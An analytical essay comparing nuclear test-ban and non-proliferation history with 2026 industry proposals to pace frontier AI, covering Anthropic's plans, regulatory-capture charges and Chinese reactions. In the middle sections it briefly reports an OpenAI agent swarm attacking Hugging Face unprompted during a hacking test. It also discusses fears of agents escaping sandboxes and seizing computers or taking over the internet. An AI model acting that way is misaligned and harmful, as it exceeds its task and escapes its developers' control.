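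Supporters of a halt rarely relied on the American lead alone. In the summer of 1958, Keeny forwarded papers from Killian's office with his *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*. One paper argued that a halt would benefit America militarily and that an earlier one would have preserved a much bigger lead. It also said a halt would ease tension, set a precedent for inspection inside the Soviet Union and respond to fear of fallout. Another paper raised the possibility of using a halt to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

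General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, judged after visiting the Nevada test site that a halt to testing would on balance make the United States somewhat less secure. He thought the government might have to accept this under pressure from world opinion, and would then have to present the result as a "triumph". Many of the people most attached to American superiority, such as Strauss, Teller and the military chiefs, opposed a halt, while those who most stressed the American lead usually had other reasons for wanting to stop. An official who fears an arms race may well talk about national advantage to persuade colleagues who do not, so a memo about preserving a lead is weaker evidence of its writer's motive than it appears to be.

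Each side tested as much as it could before stopping. The Soviet Union announced a halt at the end of March 1958, and Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that this seemed peculiar after a Soviet test series "of unprecedented intensity". *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July Eisenhower planned to do much the same, by having the Atomic Energy Commission add to Hardtack, the US test series, any tests that it and the Defense Department really needed. On 22 August he offered to stop for a year. All three nuclear powers tested again in September and October, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

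The Soviet Union had asked for a freeze, although a laggard that is catching up should normally refuse one. Bethe's panel suggests a reason. It expected the Soviet Union to have warheads that met most of its major military needs by the end of 1958, so being second in warhead design would no longer matter much. Inspection was more of a problem, because it would have shown the United States how far ahead it was. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position", so he had a reason to refuse them even if he never meant to cheat.

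The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Fallout and China's bomb

President Kennedy wanted a test ban mainly to respond to worldwide opposition to testing and to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. His government worried most about China, which had begun a bomb programme in the mid-1950s.

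The fear of fallout was justified. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study which tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But negotiators could not agree on how to check a ban on all tests. According to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the United States had wanted about 20 inspections a year and was willing to come down to six or even five, while Khrushchev offered two or three. On 15 July 1963 he withdrew even that offer, and Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, accepted a narrower ban that needed no inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

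Those terms served both of Kennedy's purposes. Explosions in the atmosphere caused nearly all the fallout. They were also the cheapest way to test a first bomb, so banning them was hardest on countries that had not yet tested one. The United States and the Soviet Union could afford to test underground, and did so hundreds more times. Either concern alone, children's health or China, could have led a government to sign the same text.

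Harriman had instructions to explore whether the Soviet Union would join the United States in acting against China's nuclear programme. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, he reported using talk of stopping the spread of weapons "to hammer away at China", and said that the Soviet side had repeatedly brushed the subject off. He concluded that the treaty was useful to Khrushchev in another way, because if most countries signed and China did not, China would look like the one nation unwilling to cooperate on a subject that poorer countries felt strongly about. Washington did not expect China to sign either. Harriman's instructions of 23 July, quoted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (1963), noted that China had already indicated it would not.

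On 31 July, five days before the ceremony, the Chinese government issued a statement calling the treaty "a big fraud". It accused the three nuclear powers of trying to consolidate their monopoly and restrain countries that lived under nuclear threat, since the treaty left the three free to test underground and to keep making and stockpiling weapons. China proposed instead a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. Such a ban would have removed the three powers' lead, which the treaty preserved. China risked nothing by proposing it, because nobody expected the superpowers to agree.

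Chinese leaders did not know how far American planning had gone. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff produced a study of how to make China accept a test ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to a nuclear attack on its weapons plants. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes the study among other declassified papers. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, officials also discussed bombing and covert raids, and talked with Taiwan's government about preventive action. A diary entry published in Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) records that the subject came up on 21 June at a White House meeting about the test ban talks. The government had cut that passage from its official documentary history.

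It is less clear how close Kennedy came to ordering an attack. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe a serious search for ways to stop China, while the historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no specific action in mind when he wrote to Harriman. Khrushchev did not take up the American hints and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb. Robert Johnson of the State Department similarly argued that a nuclear China might be less reckless than people feared. According to the National Security Archive, a major department study in October 1963 recognised that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike.

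China tested its first bomb the following month. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, but it contained uranium, which they had underestimated China's progress in enriching. A country left out of an agreement may be closer to success than the parties think. China and France both refused to sign the test ban. China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980 and France until 1974.

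China called the treaty a fraud and was right about one American motive. But the treaty also ended atmospheric testing by the countries that did most of it, which reduced people's exposure to fallout everywhere, including in China.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American and Soviet interests had already begun to converge. In August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that their countries might disagree about which new nuclear powers would be most dangerous, but that both would be better off if there were none. The Soviets were thinking of West Germany and the Americans mainly of China. This shared interest led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

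The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of its civil nuclear material. The cut-off date was 18 months before the signing, so no government could gain the better status by rushing to test.

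China benefited from ignoring the 1963 test ban. It first tested a bomb 26 months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, so it could join the treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India, which tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. A rule that an established group writes against newcomers may therefore protect the most recent newcomer.

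The non-nuclear members got two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or penalty. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock of warheads rose from just under 40,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, then fell to about 12,000 by 2025. The nuclear powers could cite these large cuts to critics who objected that none of the five had disarmed after half a century.

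India had objected from the start that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons much more than countries with them. In 1998, soon after India tested five more devices, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in Foreign Affairs. He complained that the treaty used a date alone to permanently divide countries into those that could have nuclear weapons and those that could not.

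India also had a more specific reason to refuse. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China got the bomb two years later. The treaty would have given India a permanently lower status than a neighbour that had recently beaten it.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make a related charge in more neutral language. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the treaty and the rules around it as collusion between the superpowers, like a cartel in which established producers cooperate to keep others out of the market. Each superpower lost influence when a weaker state, even a friendly one, got the bomb, because that state then needed less protection. Either superpower would have struggled to stop the spread alone, since a state under pressure from one could turn to the other. By cooperating, they could press their own allies and isolate everyone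 else.

Some of the history fits this account well. The Soviet Union refused China a sample bomb in 1959, and the United States stopped South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s. The Soviet and US governments also cooperated in 1977, though they were competing almost everywhere else. The Soviet government told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure helped prevent it.

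But many countries without the bomb wanted the treaty for their own reasons. Ireland, a neutral country, began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. Latin American governments signed a treaty in February 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, more than a year before the global treaty was ready. Other governments wanted help with nuclear power or were content with American protection. A few, including South Korea's, joined under pressure.

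A country without the bomb is often more worried about its neighbours than about a distant superpower. Suppose four neighbours can each build a bomb, and each gains 3 units of security from having one but loses 2 for every neighbour that has one. Each does better by building, whatever the others do. But if all four build, each gains 3 and loses 6, leaving it 3 units worse off than if none had. A treaty that stops all four prevents that loss, even though it takes nothing away from the superpowers. Governments could resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers and still conclude that a world with 25 nuclear powers would be worse.

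This reasoning is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's. Ireland could propose a treaty but could not make South Africa obey it, whereas the superpowers could. Collusion helps explain how the rules could be enforced, while fear of neighbours helps explain why so many governments accepted them voluntarily. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though alliances and the cost of a nuclear programme also kept the number down.

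### India's refusal and Pakistan's

India turned against a test ban as its own situation changed. In 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was among the first leaders to call for a standstill on nuclear testing, and in 1993 India co-sponsored a UN resolution with the United States for a complete ban. Three years later, with the text nearly finished, India refused to sign. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the General Assembly that India would never accept "this unequal treaty, not now, nor later".

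By 1996, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and India one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not computer simulations or laboratory experiments that stop short of one. India argued that countries with decades of test data could use these methods to keep improving their weapons, while a country with a single test could not. It also objected that the nuclear powers would not accept a deadline for disarmament. Before signing the treaty, France carried out a last series of tests in the Pacific in 1995–96, partly to collect data for simulations, and China tested until July 1996.

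India had another reason not to sign the test ban treaty, though it did not say so publicly. Signing would have ended its chance to test more advanced designs. It had prepared to test in late 1995 but held back after American satellites spotted the work and Washington objected. It tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The treaty has never come into force because all 44 countries on a named list, including India, must ratify it first, but most of the nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway.

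Pakistan has made a similar objection to a proposed ban on producing more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, which governments have discussed since the 1990s. The usual version would leave existing stocks alone, and Pakistan says this would lock in India's larger supply. From 2009 Pakistan blocked negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus, and went on producing plutonium.

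How far India is ahead of Pakistan depends on what is counted. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. But India also has several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection, which Pakistan counts as material for future bombs. Pakistan also complains that India has been able to import uranium for its power stations and save its own for weapons since 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology made an exception for it. India supports a production ban in principle but opposes including existing stocks. It is comfortable with a freeze that would leave Pakistan behind, although it rejected one that would have left India behind China and the United States.

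### From nuclear weapons to AI

Governments repeatedly rushed to test nuclear weapons before a halt, and an AI agreement would give developers a similar incentive to rush. The incentive would be strongest if the cut-off date were known in advance, because any lab close to the level required for an exemption could gain a permanent one by finishing one more training run. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by choosing a date that had already passed. An AI treaty could do the same, but it would then exempt only those already ahead, and every other developer could complain of discrimination, as India did about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

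If the United States and China agreed on a trigger, they would share an interest in imposing it on everyone else, as the superpowers did in the 1960s. France, India or the Gulf states might then call the agreement a cartel, with some reason. But they might still accept it if they worried more about what their neighbours would do with advanced AI than about staying behind the United States and China.

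An AI halt would be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, in the open, releases radioactive material that can drift across borders. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts thought that about 170 monitoring posts could identify most underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. No instrument outside a data centre can measure what a model inside it can do, and the chips that do ordinary commercial work can also train a forbidden model.

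AI developers would also give up much more by stopping than the nuclear powers did. Nuclear tests brought in no revenue, and by 1958 the superpowers could foresee the limits of warhead design. The Soviet Union could accept second-best warheads because those warheads could already destroy any city. Nobody has identified a comparable point beyond which AI progress stops mattering, so a laggard that accepts a freeze cannot know how much it is giving up.

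Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in the source of the danger. An advanced design does not make a stored bomb explode, and the five nuclear powers could argue that their own weapons were under control while new arsenals would add to the risk. Many supporters of an AI trigger fear that developers will lose control of the system. If they are right, a model past the trigger is dangerous in the leader's hands too, and exempting the leader would allow the kind of system the trigger was meant to prevent.

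## The 2026 pacing proposals and how those behind read them

Most proposals to hold back frontier AI have so far come from the leading firms, whereas governments proposed the limits on nuclear weapons. The firms have asked for pacing, not a halt. Between June and November 2026, their requests grew from an option to pause to a list of laws for Congress to pass. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made most of these requests, so people who suspect the leaders of wanting to keep rivals behind have mostly argued about Anthropic.

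### From an option to pause to a speed limit

The first request came in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems. It thought full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready. It wanted the world to be able to pause, provided developers could verify that the others had paused too. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic planned to spend the next few months working out with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice. It continued to train and release models in the meantime.

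In July, staff at rival labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". As AI Futures Project quotes it, they wanted government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described the aim as being able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories were not yet asking for the slowdown itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, lists Amodei and several of his co-founders among them, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. The OpenAI signatures make it harder to see the letter as Anthropic's scheme against its main American rival, though the two companies could still share an interest in holding back everyone else.

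AI Futures Project defines pacing as influencing when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, pacing requires a specified level, as a halt does, so drafters would face the same dispute over where to set it.

On 12 September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. His first reason for the new view was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without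 being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei had seen little point in the pause that many people demanded in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

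Anthropic took the first of his plan's three steps on its own by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Infobae notes that this lets outsiders check Anthropic's work without slowing it down, and that any real slowdown in the September plan depended on somebody else.

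In the second step, AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* describes the "checkpoints" Amodei has in mind. A developer whose model reached capability X could not go further until it showed that the model met safety standards Y and Z. For example, if a model could break out of most common sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI, its developer would have to show that the model had practically no tendency to escape and seize large numbers of computers.

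A checkpoint is a capability trigger that stops each developer when it reaches a set level and lets it continue once it passes the safety test. It works like a common ceiling that rises separately for each developer. The leader reaches it first, so it has to wait first. But a leader with a large safety team might also pass quickly, while a follower with fewer researchers might wait longer at the same level.

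Rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and Infobae reports that this step would need an antitrust waiver from the US government. Competition law exists partly to stop established firms from agreeing to spend less on improving their products. An exemption limited to safety standards would therefore be easier to defend than one that let companies discuss release dates and training budgets.

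The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, for which Amodei set out four levels of ambition. From lowest to highest, they are a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing of models before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a worldwide limit on the pace of AI or even a pause, which he thought unlikely. He compared the speed limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The 1972 agreement let each side keep an advantage, since it froze the number of missile launchers, in which the Soviet Union was ahead, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, in which the United States was ahead. China would probably want a similar balance before it accepted a speed limit.

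On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess risks before training or internally using a new model, submit models to government or licensed testers, and admit embedded evaluators. The principles also included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a power to hold back models too capable for their safeguards.

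Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains how both would work. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and suggests that a body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should set the thresholds. He gives no values for them, so nobody can tell whether they would be early or late triggers.

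Amodei again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi objects that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. The answer would also bear on the charge that Amodei wants to lock in a lead. A leader who wanted to do that by freezing everyone in place would ask for a halt, and Amodei keeps rejecting one.

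### Anthropic's own slowdown

Anthropic has begun with much less than it asks of Congress. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants the company to stop altogether and says this offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's Claude would bring AI to a critical level.

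Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits on the delay, because a developer could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the waiting period he wants in law could eliminate the entire lead he wants to keep, unless Chinese labs also slowed down.

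The company has also moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but between 12 and 23 percent of a six- to 12-month lead over China. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back more against OpenAI and Google than it sets the United States back against China. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

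### Tighter controls on China

Amodei would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants to increase that lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that their companies have room to be careful. He would penalise distillation and stop American companies from selling AI chips to China. HK01 reports that he hopes the United States can widen its lead over the next three to five years and then use some of it to slow down.

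In November he also asked for limits on China's remote access to data centres, and thezvi lists three bills that he supports. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check where advanced chips end up, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt similar controls on chipmaking equipment.

To see the effect of combining pacing with controls, suppose again that a leader is at 100 and a laggard at 94, each gaining a point a month. Suppose also that pacing would halve the leader's speed and that controls on chips and distillation would halve the laggard's.

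| Policy | Leader and laggard after 12 months | Time the laggard then needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 112 and 106 | 6 months |
| Pacing only | 106 and 106 | None |
| Pacing and controls | 106 and 100 | 12 months |
| Controls only | 112 and 100 | 24 months |

Pacing alone would erase the lead in a year. If the controls worked this well, the leader could slow down and stay six points ahead, while the laggard would need twice as long as before to catch up. The laggard would in effect bear the burden of the leader's caution. Controls without pacing would be even worse for the laggard, and they are closer to Washington's actual policy. China would therefore gain from the pacing in Amodei's package and lose from the controls.

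A person who cared only about safety could want both halves. If a careless competitor is about to catch up, the leader has little time to be careful, and slowing the competitor gives the leader more. Anthropic's policy paper on the American-Chinese race in 2028 argues similarly that a "commanding lead" for democracies would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. But the company also has a commercial interest in at least the penalties on distillation, which would protect its product from copying.

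Amodei was already asking for tighter chip controls in January 2025, long before he thought anyone could slow AI down, so he did not invent the controls to go with pacing. But a Chinese reader could just as easily conclude that pacing is the latest argument for an old demand, and Amodei's own statements support that reading. He promises that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, thinks Amodei is agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

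### What Beijing's officials, newspapers and scholars said

Two days after the September essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. He criticized how Amodei had presented the problem but did not address whether AI was advancing too fast.

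State newspapers were more direct about motives. In an editorial the same day, China Daily called the statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It argued that Americans were turning to restrictions on software because controls on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. It compared the three companies' plans for coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also wanted the Chinese and American governments to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and saw their coming talks as an opportunity to do so.

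The scholars quoted in Global Times were less uniform in their views. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages. An early trigger would face the same suspicion. But his main complaint about Washington was that its preoccupation with containing China might push safety and long-term risks aside, whereas China Daily accused American executives of misusing the subject of safety.

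Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's Ministry of Commerce, told Global Times that Americans assume other countries would do to them what they would do to others. He too wanted the major economies to coordinate. State newspapers choose which scholars and remarks to quote, so these interviews show what Beijing was willing to publish and are only a rough guide to what Chinese experts think.

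China's updated AI safety framework, published that same Monday, gives a better idea of how the country sees the danger. The framework, which the Standardisation Administration of China published under the supervision of the country's internet regulator, found a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI. It said that whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". Chinese officials had therefore recognised the process that alarmed Amodei, in much the same terms, on the day their spokesman accused people like him of fearmongering. The two positions are consistent, because officials could share his fear of the technology and still reject a remedy that included tighter controls on China.

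Some Chinese researchers had gone further in March 2024. At a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. They were not speaking for their government, and the limit is not binding. But it applied equally to everyone, and it was close to the one Amodei now proposes, which he was not asking for then.

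Chinese commentators outside government could also take the fear of AI seriously but distrust the person expressing it. She Zongming's DoNews column *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* compares advanced AI to a kung fu manual in a Jin Yong novel. Fighters kill one another over the manual until a master named Wang Chongyang wins it in a contest, seals it away and forbids his disciples to study it. Wang could do this because the others respected his skill and character, he did not make a living by selling the manual, and every school accepted him as a judge. She Zongming finds the fear of AI reasonable but thinks Amodei is no Wang Chongyang. Amodei's proposal also differs from Wang's solution, since his company would keep studying the manual, only more slowly.

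### Slowing down and refusing to slow down

Within days of Amodei's essay, Global Times published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts argue that the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse are both trying to contain China and preserve American supremacy. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold labs accountable for what they built but also to stay ahead.

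Calling for a slowdown and refusing one cannot both be evidence of a wish to contain China. Suppose an observer thinks it 60 percent likely that a certain American wants containment. If people who want it and people who don't are equally likely to call for a slowdown, the estimate should stay at 60 percent after the American calls for one. The call should raise the estimate only if people who want containment are more likely to make it, and then a refusal should lower it.

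The theory could still be true, since people with the same goal often disagree about how to reach it. But the evidence for it has to come from something other than their positions on speed. Amodei, Johnson and Bessent have all said they want the United States to stay ahead. This gives the theory some support, though it doesn't show that staying ahead is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

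The industry analyst Ma Jihua gave Qi a more testable version, saying that those who are ahead and find it harder to stay there want everyone else to slow down. Qi supports this with a JPMorgan note, which found that two open-weight Chinese models released that summer came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay is modest evidence against that prediction, because the delay is short and may have set the company back by less than six weeks.

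The day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump dismissed AI's critics as "very negative forces" who warned of things that would not happen. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman answered that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Trump rejects a general slowdown but will accept checks on particular models. Fortune reported in July that his administration had spent two months limiting and selectively releasing advanced models, with few clear rules, and that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. At the end of September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

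Beijing's newspapers described pacing as a plan to keep China behind, while many in Washington feared that it would help China get ahead. Each side focused on a different half of the package, which combined an American slowdown with controls on chips and distillation. The slowdown alone would shrink the American lead, as Johnson and Trump fear, but effective controls could preserve it, as Chinese commentators suspect. Amodei shares some of Washington's fear. He told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

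The president's refusal also counts against the view that an American slowdown would obviously lock in American dominance. Trump wants that dominance at least as much as Amodei does, has far better intelligence about China's progress, and still thinks slowing down would endanger it. He could be mistaken, or he could be right that a slowdown would hurt the country, even though Amodei's company would gain from it. A company that can spend less on its next model and keep its customers may profit from a slowdown even if its government loses.

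Because of this split, China has not received an offer from anyone with the authority to make one. Amodei cannot bind the United States, and the president, who could negotiate for it, refuses to slow down. Beijing has rejected an essay by a company's chief executive that combined slower American progress with new restrictions on China. That rejection is weak evidence of how it would respond to a formal proposal for a common ceiling.

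Some American legislators want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Casar responded to the November essay by saying that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would set a common ceiling within the United States, which China would be free to exceed. Neither legislator leads the government, and Johnson has said that Congress will not take the lead on AI safety.

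### Rivals and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a firm gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had pressed for regulation even when people accused it of capture, hype or "doomerism", and the November essay drew more accusations. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post that renamed the first essay "We Must Regulate My Competition".

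Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, alleges that the organisations likely to evaluate AI companies have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders, and that regulation would therefore put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. It does not show that any evaluator has favoured the company. But few people know how to test frontier models, and in such a small field many of them have worked together or share funders. A law could require evaluators to disclose their ties and bar them from inspecting a rival of any company that funds them.

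Freedom Bunker reports a different argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He says that rules written for labs that can afford large legal teams let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks that Amodei worries at length about making AI behave but not at all about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam's company sells an application and does not compete at the frontier, so he has less to gain from this argument than an excluded rival would.

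Amodei partly answers this by limiting his proposed law to frontier companies. Small developers would not pay for the tests until they reached the frontier, when they would already be spending heavily on training. A company trying to enter at that level might still be at a disadvantage, since Anthropic already has evaluators, security staff and experience writing risk reports. Amodei also opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A firm that only wanted to write its own rules would probably have sought protection from lawsuits and a ban on stricter state laws.

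The waiting period could help the followers, depending on how it is worded. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would make the leader wait, while a follower whose new model only matched the best existing one could immediately use it to develop the next. If the law instead covered any model much better than its developer's last one, followers would wait too, and those improving fastest would wait most often. A company that wanted to protect a lead would prefer the second wording.

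Freedom Bunker quotes another sceptic who noticed that Amodei called for a limit just as Google seemed to be approaching recursive self-improvement. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed first place on an index of coding ability. If Anthropic expected Google to overtake it, it would have reason to want a freeze that preserved its lead. But the dates fit this explanation poorly, because Anthropic had raised the possibility of a pause in June and Amodei had asked for a slowdown in September, before any of those models came out.

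Not every company that was behind objected. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both backed the September essay, although Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up. A company in that position has reason to welcome anything that slows the leaders, so Musk's support is no better evidence of fear than Amodei's.

Mandatory testing threatens open-weight developers more than closed companies with equally capable models. If a test shows that a model could help an attacker, a closed company can monitor its users, refuse some requests or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its model's parameters can't do any of these things. A regulator could therefore apply the same test to both and block only the open model. The danger might justify that, but blocking it would also remove some of the closed companies' cheapest competition.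 Amodei could show that he had considered this problem by saying which safeguards would let an open model pass.

Another worry is that the rules would be too weak to hold anyone back. thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify one that Meta, Musk's xAI or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one set of documents to satisfy a Californian law and another that reflects what it really does. He also reports that the labs have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, because access is expensive and companies have secrets to protect. If he is right, neither foreign nor American rivals could rely on these evaluators to confirm that a leader had slowed down.

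Some critics think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told followers in June that the big AI companies were all joining the "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Scientific American also quoted a sceptic named Giansiracusa, who said more AI-written code showed the technology was helpful and was no cause for concern. The July attack and the autumn's releases, which came after these remarks, make it harder to dismiss the danger as hype.

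Anthropic's finances add to the suspicion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, at a valuation that Hot Air puts at about $1.5 trillion, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its principles. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the November essay came out, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think that a six-week delay and a 14-day wait would do the company much harm.

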